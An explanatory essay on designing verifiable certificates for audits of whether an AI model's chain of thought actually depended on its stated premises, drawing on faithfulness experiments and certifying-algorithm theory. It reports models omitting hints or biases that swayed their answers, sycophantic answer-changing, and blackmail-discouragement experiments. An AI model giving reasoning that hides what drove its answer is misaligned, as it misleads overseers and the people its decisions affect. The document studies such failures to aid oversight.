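# What a Checkable Certificate of an AI Reasoning Audit Should Contain

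## Background on AI reasoning, premises and audits

A reasoning audit tests whether an AI model's answer rested on the grounds the model gave for it. The models concerned are large language models, which are programs that respond to questions by producing text. Many now write out some working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People who have to live with an answer, or defend it, tend to read the chain of thought as the explanation for it. Auditors test reasoning because experiments since 2023 have shown that this reading can be badly wrong. However, other people then have to trust the auditor's finding. A certificate is the bundle of claims, records and proofs that an auditor could hand over so that others can check the finding themselves. No such certificate is standard practice yet.

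### How a model writes its reasoning

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network takes in all the text so far, including the user's question, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The model generates a chain of thought in the same way. Each reasoning step becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can draw on all of its working when it writes the answer. This can make answers considerably more accurate. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that one model's accuracy on algebra word problems rose from 28% to 43% when it reasoned first.

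Suppose a benefits office uses a model of this kind to rule on applications. The model receives one applicant's file and the rules of the scheme, then writes a short chain of thought that cites five premises. (A premise is a statement that the model received or generated as a ground for its answer.) The premises are that the applicant is an adult, lives in the district, has savings under the ceiling, does not already receive the benefit, and has a yearly income of 18,000 against a limit of 20,000. The model concludes that the applicant is eligible. An auditor later examines the system and claims that this ruling depended on the income, meaning roughly that the model would have ruled otherwise had the income been too high.

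The chain of thought cannot establish that claim. When the model writes "eligible", its network can draw on the five cited premises, but also on the rest of the file and on tendencies learned in training. Nearly every similar file in the training data may have ended in approval, or a caseworker's note may have said that the application looked fine. Either could determine the ruling, and the sentence about income would read the same. Lanham and colleagues point out that reasoning written before an answer is not necessarily its cause.

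*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that a chain of thought shows how a model reached its answer. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, do many things in parallel, while a chain of thought is a single sequence of sentences. The paper cites an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Researchers who traced the computation found a rough lookup (something near 36 plus something near 60) running alongside more exact addition. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), the AI company Anthropic conceded that there is no specific reason why a chain of thought must reflect the process behind the answer, and that a model might sometimes hide parts of that process.

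People still disagree about whether any of this should be called reasoning. John Pavlus, in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), recalls that Apple researchers described the models' accuracy collapsing under surprisingly simple conditions, and that such models later won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. An auditor does not need to settle the dispute, because whether a different income would have changed the ruling is a question of fact, whatever the process is called.

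### Evidence that stated reasoning can mislead

Faithfulness is the degree to which a chain of thought reports what produced the answer. A chain of thought can fall short by omitting something that influenced the answer, as it would if the caseworker's note had settled the ruling. It can also cite something that had no effect, such as the income if the model ignored it. Much of the best-known evidence concerns the first fault, omission.

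*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023), which Barez and colleagues summarise, was an early demonstration that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. Turpin and colleagues arranged the worked examples in a multiple-choice prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position, then asked a new question. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models' explanations never mentioned the position and gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

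Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's chain of thought affected its answers. They took chains of thought the model had written for eight sets of multiple-choice questions, cut them short or added a mistake to one sentence, and checked whether the answer changed. One question asked what share of a population owns at least four televisions, if 30% own a television and 24% of those own four or more. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the chain of thought, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. The answer in this case depended on the written reasoning, but the results varied widely by subject. The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems and less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions.

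They also reported that larger models reasoned less faithfully on most tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) suggests that a larger model may need the written reasoning less because its weights already contain the relevant knowledge. A model that can answer without the written reasoning will look unfaithful on such a test even if it is concealing nothing.

Those were general-purpose models. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested twelve open-weight models trained specifically to reason, ranging from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, some from a broad range of academic subjects and some in graduate-level science, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong option. In one hint, a Stanford professor endorsed the option. Another claimed that the model had chosen the option itself in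 an earlier conversation, and a third presented it as stolen from the answer key. The test took 41,832 runs. Young counted a hint as influential when the model switched to the hinted option, and then had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

Text hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and model size explained almost none of the difference. The type of hint mattered a great deal. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but the supposed earlier answer only 35.5%. Overall, the reasoning omitted the hint for about three in ten of the changed answers. The true problem may be larger, since Young worded the hints more explicitly than earlier researchers had. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint 74.8% of the time in this study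 and 39% in Anthropic's earlier one.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide on loans, job candidates and university places, varying one attribute of the file at a time. In one loan case, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion reversed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model cited the same debt-to-income ratio both times, but called it an insurmountable concern in one response and said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it in the other. Across 2,500 applications, it approved people with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. A sensible-looking financial argument is therefore weak evidence of what decided a case, although an effect of this size leaves most decisions unchanged and the debt ratio may still have played a part.

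A real benefits system would probably fetch the income from a database instead of reading it in a typed message, and the route may matter. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave fifteen open-weight models cues about a user's preferences, either in the user's message or as the output of a software tool. Every model was less likely to record its decision to follow the cue when the cue came through the tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. The cues were political and ethical leanings, so the finding may not apply to a number like an income.

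Other experiments found chains of thought to be more faithful. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) tested two small models on lookup puzzles. At the words where a model stated an intermediate step, they replaced the network's internal activity with activity from a run in which that step had come out differently. If the step mattered, the answer should have switched to a specific alternative that they could predict in advance. In the larger model it did so for 76.9% of steps, against 11.3% when they made the swap at random positions. Editing the written step instead gave 88.2%, so a test that uses only text can overstate how much a model relies on its stated steps. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested ordinary questions with no planted hint and found rates of unfaithful reasoning of at most 13% for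 models in commercial use, and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode.

Even a mostly faithful model can write sentences that don't affect its answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that reasoning models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ends, and that the later steps leave the answer's probability unchanged. If the benefits model had settled on "eligible" by its third premise, the sentence about income would be one of those later steps, though the income figure in the file might still have influenced the model earlier. General rates of faithfulness can't be used to determine which of these happened in a particular ruling.

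### Whether the answer is right, whether it follows, and whether the model used its premises

People who ask whether a model "reasoned properly" may mean any of three questions. The first is whether the ruling is right, which depends on the applicant's circumstances and the rules of the scheme. If the applicant really earns 23,000 and the file is out of date, the ruling is wrong however well the model argued. The second is whether the ruling follows from the premises, which anyone with the text and the rules can check by logic, without access to the model. The third is whether the model used the premises, which depends on how the model behaves and can't be settled by applying logic to the text.

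These questions can easily have different answers. A model that approves every file will be right about this applicant, and its ruling will follow from the premises it lists, even though it used none of them. Another model might rely heavily on the income but still reason badly, approving anyone under the limit and overlooking the rule on savings. Barez and colleagues describe a model that wrote 16 for the long side of a triangle, continued as though it had written the correct 13, and gave the right perimeter, which did not follow from its written steps.

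In *Interventional Grounding Audits*, Nakamura (2026) tried to measure whether a model that answers correctly has also used the premises. GPT-4o solved 50 logic puzzles whose correct proofs are known. Nakamura then replaced a term in one premise at a time with an invented word and ran the model again. In 33 of the 50 puzzles, at least one step did not respond to a change in a premise that the correct proof requires. All 33 cases involve only premises that introduce an individual ("Alex is a wumpus"), and the method is known to miss reliance on premises of this type, so the figure is better evidence about the limits of the test than about GPT-4o.

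The certificate covers only whether a premise was used. An auditor who certifies that the ruling depended on the income does not certify that the applicant is eligible, that the argument is valid, or that the caseworker's note did not also influence the ruling.

To find out whether a model used a premise, the auditor has to compare runs. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that when a model changes its answers to please the user, each response may look coherent on its own, and the fault shows only when someone compares several responses. The natural test for the benefit ruling is a probe, a rerun with one premise deliberately changed. The auditor raises the income to 22,000, leaves the rest of the file unchanged, and checks whether the model still approves.

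### Provider, auditor and verifier

The provider, here a company working for the benefits office, runs the model. The auditor tests the model. The verifier checks the audit, and might be a tribunal hearing an appeal, a regulator, or an expert hired by a rejected applicant. The verifier did not watch the probes and may have no access to the model. The verifier receives only the auditor's statement that the ruling depended on the income.

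A provider may pay its auditor and control how much the auditor sees, and an auditor who ran twenty probes could report only the five that came out well. An honest auditor can also publish a wrong figure. The first version of Nakamura's study reported that 28% of correctly solved puzzles had an unresponsive step, when the correct share was 66%. The software had garbled some of the altered premises and had matched the model's steps to the proof by number instead of by content. Nobody could have spotted the error from the 28% figure alone. Nakamura found both faults while preparing the files for a later release, then collected all the model outputs again and published the correction.

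Audit results also depend on the auditor's judgement, even when nothing has gone wrong. Young also scored the same 10,276 cases with a second procedure, a keyword search backed by a panel of three models, and the acknowledgement rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, it rose from 68.3% to 98.9%. If an auditor reports only one of these rates, the verifier cannot see that the auditor chose between them.

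The verifier also cannot count on being able to repeat the tests. Nakamura had used Claude Sonnet 4 as a second subject, but its provider no longer offered it by the time of the rerun, so Nakamura had to substitute a successor. Once a model is unavailable, the verifier has only the records. Nakamura released 4,539 files, including every altered prompt and every reply. Anyone can recompute the verdicts from these files without access to a model, but they have to trust that the replies came from GPT-4o.

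Two cryptographic tools help with these records. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes. Nakamura's release includes hashes so that users can confirm their copies are intact. A commitment is a published value that fixes data in advance without revealing it. An auditor could commit to a list of probes before running any of them and disclose the list afterwards, so that the verifier could see whether any were missing. Neither tool shows that a file's contents are genuine, because an auditor could hash and commit to made-up model replies as easily as real ones.

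## What certifying algorithms and result checkers require of a certificate

Hashes and commitments make later changes to a record detectable, but they don't determine what the record should contain. Computer scientists have worked for decades on the similar problem of how to confirm that a program's output is correct without trusting the program. Some made programs produce evidence along with each output, and others looked for quick tests of the output alone.

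### Outputs that come with a witness

An ordinary program takes an input x and returns an output y. A certifying algorithm also returns a witness w, extra data meant to show that y is correct for that x. A separate program, the checker, reads x, y and w and accepts or rejects. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) knew of more than a hundred certifying algorithms and set out a general theory of them in *Certifying Algorithms*.

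Their first example is about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. A graph is bipartite if someone can colour every point red or blue so that each line joins a red point to a blue one. If the points are pupils and the lines join pupils who must not share a classroom, the graph is bipartite when two classrooms are enough. An ordinary program would answer only yes or no, and the school could not tell whether the answer was right.

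A certifying program that answers yes also returns the two class lists. The checker confirms that each line joins pupils on different lists. If the program answers no, its witness is an odd cycle, a ring with an odd number of lines. Say that Ann can't be with Ben, Ben can't be with Cal, and Cal can't be with Ann. If Ann goes in the first room, Ben has to go in the second and Cal in the first, where Ann already is. The rooms have to alternate around any such ring, so a ring of 101 pupils fails in the same way. The checker confirms that the lines in the witness form a ring, that their number is odd, and that they are all in the graph.

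Finding these witnesses takes little extra work. The program colours one point red, its neighbours blue, their uncoloured neighbours red, and so on. If a line ends up with the same colour at both ends, the program traces the colouring back from each end to the starting point. The two paths together contain an even number of lines, so adding the line that joins their ends makes the total odd. The school only has to see that this particular cycle rules out two classrooms. It doesn't need to know the further theorem that every graph that isn't bipartite contains an odd cycle.

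McConnell and colleagues express this through a witness predicate, W(x, y, w), which is true or false for each combination of input x, output y and witness w. Whenever it is true, y must be a correct output for x. They also require checkability, meaning it is easy to determine whether W is true, and simplicity, meaning it is easy to prove that a true W guarantees a correct output. They give neither term a strict mathematical definition, and they accept that whether an algorithm qualifies is partly a matter of taste.

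The guarantee can be conditional. Binary search looks for a number in a list that should be in ascending order, reading only a few entries. If it searches 2, 5, 9, 12 for 7 and reports that 7 is absent, its witness is the adjacent entries 5 and 9. This proves that 7 is absent only if the list is in order. The same witness would pass for the list 2, 5, 9, 7, which contains 7. The witness therefore proves only that either the answer is right or the list is out of order. An audit of the benefits model would also have conditions, such as the auditor having tested the applicant's real file, and a verifier would have to confirm them separately.

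A yes-or-no answer is particularly hard to check without a witness. If a checker could test a bare "yes" or "no" faster than any program could compute the answer, a program could run the checker on both and return the one it accepted. That program would compute the answer faster than any program can, which is a contradiction. "Eligible" is a yes-or-no answer, and so is the auditor's finding that the ruling depended on the income.

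### Witnesses that prove too little or save no work

McConnell and colleagues describe two degenerate witnesses that their requirements exclude. One is a record of every step in the program's computation from x to y, which fails the requirement of simplicity. A checker can replay the steps and confirm that the program produced y. But if the classroom program has a bug that makes it skip some of the lines, the record will omit them too and the replay will still succeed. Showing that y is correct would also require a proof that the program is correct, and people use witnesses because they don't have such a proof.

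The other degenerate case has no real witness, and W simply restates the specification by accepting if y is a correct output for x. The proof that a true W guarantees a correct output is then trivial. However, the checker can only evaluate W by solving the original problem again, which here means determining whether the graph is bipartite.

A saved chain of thought is closest to the record of the computation. It looks like a log of how the model got from the file to "eligible", but a reader can treat it as evidence of what the model relied on only after establishing that the model's chains of thought are faithful. It is also a much poorer record than the one McConnell and colleagues had in mind, in which each step follows from the one before by a fixed rule, so a checker would notice a missing or invented step. No such rule connects the sentences of a chain of thought. The network's internal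 arithmetic produced them, and the text leaves that arithmetic out. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying digits in a sum that it had partly looked up.

A provider could in principle save the full record of a run, including the model's weights, the random choices and all the intermediate numbers. That would establish that this model produced this ruling from this file, but not that the ruling depended on the income. That claim is about how this run differs from one in which the income was higher, and the record covers only this run.

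People often use a chain of thought differently, by reading it and judging whether the argument is good. They are then deciding the case again with the model's text as an aid, and testing whether the ruling follows from the premises. An auditor who provides only a finding and advice to rerun the model is similarly asking the verifier to repeat the audit.

Attaching a proof that the program is correct makes the computation record usable as a witness. McConnell and colleagues use this to prove a universality theorem. Any deterministic program that accepts every input and has a formal proof of correctness also has a certifying counterpart that uses at most a constant factor more time and memory. The witness consists of the program text, the proof and the record of the computation. The checker verifies the proof, replays the record and confirms that it ends in the output y. The idea is close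 to proof-carrying code, where a program arrives with a proof that it is safe to run. The researchers had set out to show the opposite, that some programs can't be made certifying without becoming slower.

McConnell and colleagues admit that the construction isn't practical, since certification is most useful where a formal proof is out of reach. Such a proof is even harder to obtain for a language model than for a graph program. Nobody has proved that a large model rules correctly on benefit claims, and even stating what to prove would be hard. The construction also puts the whole program into the witness, which a provider with a commercial model would refuse to do. They suggest that zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a computation was correct without revealing anything else about it, might remove the need to disclose the program.

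### Checkers in the LEDA library

Much of the practical experience comes from LEDA, a library of graph and geometry programs that Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher began in 1989. One of its programs tested whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on paper with no lines crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent them a planar drawing of a graph that the program had declared non-planar. Mehlhorn and Näher took several days to find the bug, which was in their implementation of a well-known and correct algorithm. They concluded that a program should justify each answer in a form its user can easily check, and they rewrote many of LEDA's algorithms accordingly.

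The program for maximum matching shows how much simpler checking can be. Suppose the lines now join pupils willing to work together, and the school wants as many pairs as possible, with no pupil in two pairs. The program returns a list of pairs and, as its witness, a number for every pupil. Each line must either touch a pupil numbered 1 or join two pupils who share a higher number. A pupil numbered 1 can belong to at most one pair, and a group of pupils who share a higher number can form at most half as many pairs as it has members, rounded down. Adding these limits gives a ceiling on the number of pairs. With four pupils numbered 1 and three numbered 2, the ceiling is four plus one, so a list of five pairs must be the best possible.

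McConnell and colleagues report the length of the programs and their checkers:

| Problem | Lines in the program | Lines in the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum matching | 280 | 26 |
| Planarity | 900 | 130 |

They argued that any programmer should be able to get such short checkers right, but at least two such checkers contained errors. Guo, Mukhopadhyay and Cukic (2004), in *Does Your Result Checker Really Check?*, had already applied formal methods to several of LEDA's checkers and found a logical error in the one for maximum flow, the problem of how much a network can carry. Then Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013), in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, tried to prove the matching checker correct and found that it never tested whether the listed pairs were lines in the graph. A faulty program could have paired pupils who were unwilling to work together,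 and the checker would have accepted the list as long as the number of pairs equalled the ceiling.

In *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019), Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow recall that the checker's programmers had apparently taken this for granted. They also report that by 2010 nobody had found an error in any of LEDA's graph algorithms for several years, despite heavy use. A flawed checker does harm only if the program it checks also makes an error that the flaw happens to hide. This is somewhat reassuring for graph software, where errors are accidental, but less so for an audit that somebody may want to distort.

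Alkassar and colleagues repaired the checker by requiring a longer witness that states which line in the graph each pair corresponds to. They then proved separately that the checker accepts exactly when the witness predicate is true and that a true predicate guarantees a maximum matching. An audit certificate needs both kinds of argument, because a checker might miscount the results of an auditor's probes, or count them correctly when the count doesn't support the claim. Even with these proofs, a verifier must still take some things on trust once the checker accepts, and these make up the trusted base. For example, the researchers verified a hand translation of the checker into C, but LEDA itself runs a C++ version.

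The input belongs to the trusted base too. Suppose a program has to sort the list 3, 1, 2 and returns 1, 1, 1. The output is in order, so a checker that looks only at the order will accept it. The checker also has to confirm that the output contains the same numbers as the input, so it needs the original list. If the program can overwrite that list with 1, 1, 1, the checker will miss the error. McConnell and colleagues recommend that the checker either keep a private copy of the input or monitor every change to it.

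The comparison takes about as much work as sorting, unless the program supplies extra information. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, an article in Communications of the ACM, describes a sorting program that also records where in the input each number came from. With this witness, a checker can confirm that the output is correct in time proportional to the length of the list. The witness depends only on what sorting means, not on how a particular program sorts, so one checker works for every sorting program that supplies it. Similarly, a common format for audit certificates could let verifiers use the same checker for different auditors.

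### Checking an output without a witness

Some checkers need no witness. Schoolchildren used to test multiplication by "casting out nines", which means adding the digits of each number until one digit is left. To check that 23 × 14 is 322, reduce the factors to 5 and 5, then multiply them to get 25, which reduces to 7. The digits of 322 also add up to 7, so the answer passes. The wrong answer 232 passes too, because the method misses any error that is a multiple of nine, and swapping two digits always produces one. McConnell and colleagues show that a similar test becomes reliable if the checker replaces nine with a prime number picked at random from a large enough range.

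Blum and Kannan (1995) developed a theory of result checkers in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*. As McConnell and colleagues summarise it, the checker receives a program and one input, and it may make random choices and run the program on other inputs. If the program is correct on every input, the checker must accept with high probability. If the program's output on the given input is wrong, the checker must reject with high probability. If that output is right but the program fails on other inputs, the checker may accept or reject.

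Related work on addition shows how running the program on other inputs can produce a correct answer when the original input would fail. Suppose a program adds most pairs of numbers correctly but fails on a few, and someone needs 17 + 25. They can pick a random number, say 40, and have the program compute 17 + 40 and 25 − 40, then add the results, 57 and −15, to get 42. Even if the program always fails on 17 and 25, it is likely to add the new pairs correctly because the random number changes which pairs it has to add.

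An auditor who probes a model also runs it on altered inputs and compares the answers. Arithmetic determines how the answers to the three additions must be related, but no theorem relates the benefits model's answer on one file to its answer on another. The auditor can therefore compare the two answers but can't use one to prove that the other is right.

McConnell and colleagues insist on simple checkers because they think programmers can be trusted only with the simplest tasks. The errors in LEDA suggest that programmers may make mistakes even on those. Blum and Kannan, by contrast, allow a checker to be as complicated as its designer likes, provided that it runs fast enough, and assume that it is correct.

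In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a simple test that checks the product of two matrices, which are grids of numbers, without recomputing it. The program being checked receives n-by-n matrices A and B and returns a matrix C that should equal AB. The checker picks a column x of n random zeros and ones. It multiplies B by x and then A by the result, and separately multiplies C by x. If the two resulting columns differ, C is wrong.

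Here is a small case, with zeros and ones as the only numbers and 1 + 1 counting as 0. Let A have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and let B have the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). The correct product has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 1), but the program returns (1, 1) and (1, 1), with an error in the top left corner. There are four possible columns x:

| Random column x | A(Bx) | Cx | Error found? |
|---|---|---|---|
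| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | No |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | Yes |

Half of the choices of x expose the error in this example, and at least half do so for any wrong C. If C is wrong, then AB − C has a 1 somewhere, say in its third column. Whatever the other entries of x are, switching the third entry between 0 and 1 changes the result for the row containing that 1, so one of the two values must reveal the error. Each round therefore misses an error with probability at most 1/2, and twenty independent rounds miss it with probability at most 1 in 1,048,576. The guarantee requires the checker to pick x after the program has returned C. If the program had access to x = (0, 1) beforehand, it could return the wrong matrix above and pass the check.

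Each round takes about n² operations, while every known method of recomputing the product takes a higher power of n. In November 2026, OpenAI released a proof, with a version formalised in the proof assistant Lean, that the lowest possible power is 9/4 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). Many researchers had expected it to be 2, which would have left the check with almost no speed advantage for large matrices. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) independently gives an explicit method whose power can be made arbitrarily close to 9/4.

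The theoretical gap is modest, a factor of 10 at n = 10,000 ignoring constants, but practical software is far from the theoretical limit. At that size, the ordinary row-by-column method needs a trillion multiplications, while twenty rounds of Freivalds's test need about six billion.

People who don't trust the source of the 9/4 result can still check its proof. Go Check Yourself (2026), in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, rebuilt the computer-readable version and ran it successfully through two separate proof checkers. Neither check required information about the AI that found the proof.

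### Programs that make random choices

Freivalds's checker is random, but the program it checks need not be. Randomness in the program causes a different difficulty. A Monte Carlo algorithm makes random choices and sometimes returns a wrong answer. McConnell and colleagues suppose that one that is right with probability at least 3/4 also returns a witness that a deterministic checker can test just as quickly. A user could then rerun the algorithm until the checker accepted a witness. This would take at most 4/3 attempts on average, and the answer would always be right.

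The witness would turn an algorithm that is sometimes wrong into an equally fast one that is always right. Such algorithms may not exist for every problem, and they can be hard to find where they do. For example, a very fast Monte Carlo algorithm finds a network's minimum cut, the set of links with the least total weight whose removal splits the network in two, but McConnell and colleagues knew of no witness for its answer. Their argument implies that finding a witness would be as much of an achievement as finding a better algorithm, though it doesn't rule out a witness in any particular case. The alternative is to accept a checker that can itself be wrong with some small probability.

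They extend their universality theorem to random programs if the program also computes a function, meaning that for each input on which it finishes, it returns one particular output with probability at least 7/8. Their example of a program that fails this condition receives descriptions of ten computer programs and guesses at random whether each will ever stop running. It succeeds if at least one guess is right, which happens with probability 1,023/1,024, yet there seems to be no way to check a given set of guesses.

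A language model also makes a random choice for each token, with no guarantee that one answer will dominate. If the benefits model approves the same file in 14 runs out of 20, it has no single ruling on that file, and an auditor who ran it once before and once after raising the income could see a change that was pure chance. The claim therefore has to be about rates, such as how much less often the model approves when the income is too high. A checker can count the approvals in a set of records exactly, but inferring the model's underlying rate from those counts always leaves some chance of error, which shrinks as the auditor collects more runs. The provider could make the software pick the most probable token every time, but the audit would then describe that setting, which may not be the one used for real applicants.

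### Where an audit differs from a computation

Certifying algorithms are designed so that the user can ignore how the output and the witness were produced, which Alkassar and colleagues write is "of no concern to the user". McConnell and colleagues count this as protection against tampering, because if someone has interfered with the program and the checker still accepts, the user has a correct answer. An audit claim, however, is about how the output was produced. A model that relied on the income and one that approves everybody can produce the same text, so a checker that sees only the file, the ruling and the chain of thought has to give the same verdict on both, and that verdict will be wrong for one of them.

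The framework still applies if the audit, rather than the ruling, is treated as the computation. The input x is the model together with the file, the output y is the auditor's finding, and the witness w consists of the records of the probes. For a model that always picks the most probable token, the witness predicate might be that the auditor raised the income to 22,000 and changed nothing else, and that the model then replied "not eligible". This would satisfy the simplicity requirement, because if those really are the model's replies, the finding follows almost by definition.

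A checker for a sorting program can keep its own copy of the input list, but a tribunal can't normally keep a copy of a commercial language model, so it receives replies that the auditor says came from the model. A checker that counts these replies without verifying their origin would have much the same flaw as LEDA's matching checker, which compared the number of pairs with the ceiling but didn't check that the pairs were in the graph.

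Natural language also makes certificates harder to check. McConnell and colleagues observe that nobody can write a checker for a problem without defining it rigorously, and that trying to do so tends to expose unnoticed assumptions. An early LEDA program, for instance, worked only if every point in the graph had at least one line, which its specification didn't mention. The benefits model might answer "eligible" in one run and "the applicant appears to qualify, subject to confirmation of savings" in the next. Before a checker can compare the two, someone has to decide whether they are the same ruling and write a procedure that converts both to a standard form (normalisation). The choice of procedure can matter a great deal, as it did with Young's two ways of scoring the same cases. The office could avoid the problem for the ruling by requiring the model to finish with one of two fixed words,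 but the reasoning steps would still be free text.

The auditor's claim needs the same treatment, because "the ruling depended on the income" is too vague to write a checker for. The auditor could raise the income to 20,001 or to 60,000, and the model might approve the first and refuse the second. The file may also contain payslips that add up to 18,000. Changing only the stated income would then make the file contradictory, while changing the payslips too would alter more than one premise.

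## What it means for reasoning to depend on a premise

"The ruling depended on the income" can mean at least four things: that the chain of thought mentions the income, that the conclusion follows from the rules only because the income is under the limit, that the model would have ruled differently on a different income, or, more specifically, that the income affected the ruling by changing what the model wrote before it. A checker has to know which of these the auditor is claiming, because each needs different evidence.

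### Four senses of dependence

Here are four imaginary models. All of them approve the applicant with an income of 18,000, but they treat the income differently:

| How the model treats the income | Text mentions it | Ruling changes with it | Effect passes through the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone and cites all five premises | Yes | No | No |
| Settles the ruling from the income before writing, then cites it | Yes | Yes | No |
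| Never cites the income, but describes low earners as "in need" and approves anyone it has described that way | No | Yes | Yes |
| Compares the income with the limit in writing and follows the result | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The logical sense has no column because it is the same for all four. The scheme refuses anyone with an income over 20,000, so the conclusion "eligible" requires the income premise however the model behaves. A verifier can confirm this from the rules, though overlapping premises make it harder. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a program that converts logic problems to a standard form and picks out the premises the conclusion needs. The program picked the wrong premises in 16 of 190 English problems, largely where general statements overlapped. If the benefits file states the income twice, the conclusion needs one of the two statements, but either is enough.

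The easiest check is whether the reasoning mentions the premise, but even the model that approves everyone passes it. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) therefore measures separately how strongly each concept in a question affects the answer and how often the model's explanations mention that concept, and it defines a model as faithful if the two match. Premise dependence concerns only the effect. A step or answer depends on a premise if it would have been different had the premise been different.

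### A formula for the effect

A model's answer can vary between runs, so the effect has to be a difference between probabilities:

effect = P(original conclusion, premise as stated) − P(original conclusion, premise altered)

Suppose the model approves the real file in 96 of 100 runs, but approves it in only 11 of 100 after the auditor raises the income to 22,000. The estimated effect is 0.96 − 0.11 = 0.85. A model that approves everyone scores 0, and a negative score would mean that the higher income made approval more likely.

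The formula is close to a definition by the philosopher David Lewis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains. Lewis first proposed in 1973 that one event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. That is too strict when chance is involved. If someone turns up a dial that makes a bomb more likely to explode, and it explodes, they have helped to cause the explosion even though the bomb might have gone off anyway. Lewis later required only that the effect would have been "much less" likely without the cause.

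To find out whether the effect passes through the written reasoning, the auditor has to mix files and chains of thought from different runs. Let x be the file with an income of 18,000 and c the reasoning the model wrote for it, and let x′ and c′ be the same for 22,000. Then:

effect through the text = P(eligible, given x and c) − P(eligible, given x and c′)

effect outside the text = P(eligible, given x and c) − P(eligible, given x′ and c)

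The two need not add up to the total effect, because the model may respond differently when the file and the reasoning change together.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, applied this method to hints. They took reasoning that three small models wrote after seeing a hint, a professor's supposed answer, and placed it under the same question without the hint. The reasoning changed the probability of the hinted answer for every model and dataset, even though it apparently never mentioned the hint. However, their automated judge caught only 31% of the chains of thought that did mention a hint, so some of this reasoning may have mentioned it.

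In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) hand-picked one example of such reasoning for each of 40 questions. Without the hint, they gave the model the first sentence of the reasoning, then the first two, and so on, and sampled 100 completions from each point. The hinted answer usually became more likely gradually, with no single sentence responsible. An auditor may therefore be able to show that an effect passed through the text, but not where.

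### Choices the claim must fix

A claim that reasoning depends on a premise has to name the alternative value used to test it. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) describes the but-for test used in law, which asks whether B would have occurred without A. In Halpern's formal version, it is enough that some alternative value changes the outcome. That is too lenient for an audit, since a model that ignores the limit might still refuse an applicant with an income of ten million. If the stated income is 18,000, then 22,000 is a better alternative because the rules treat the two differently. If payslips in the file also show the income, the auditor should change them to match, because the premise is the income itself and not one sentence about it.

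Removing something and replacing it are different tests. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) removed models' reasoning, leaving dots in its place, and the answer changed at most 20% of the time in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. Substituting reasoning that supported the opposite answer changed the answer much more often. If a stated income is deleted, the model can likewise assume a suitable one.

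Altering a premise that the model wrote itself is harder. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into chains of thought to discourage models from blackmail. Handwritten sentences had little effect on the final decision, while sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated at that point had a much larger effect. A poorly matched edit can therefore make a premise look less important than it is.

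An auditor has to specify whether a claim of dependence covers the reasoning step, the final ruling, or both, and what counts as a change. The sentence "18,000 is below 20,000" will almost certainly change with the income, whether or not the ruling does. If only two rulings are possible, the formula above is enough. If the model can also refer a case to a caseworker, the formula shows that approvals fell but not what replaced them.

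A ruling can depend on a premise directly or transitively. For example, an applicant's income might lead the model to write "the income is within the limit", then "the applicant meets the financial conditions", then "eligible". The ruling depends transitively on the income if changing the income changes the ruling by any route. It depends directly if the ruling changes even when the sentences in between stay the same. The choice of definition can decide whether a result counts as an error. Nakamura recorded three changes as false positives that would arguably have been correct under a transitive definition.

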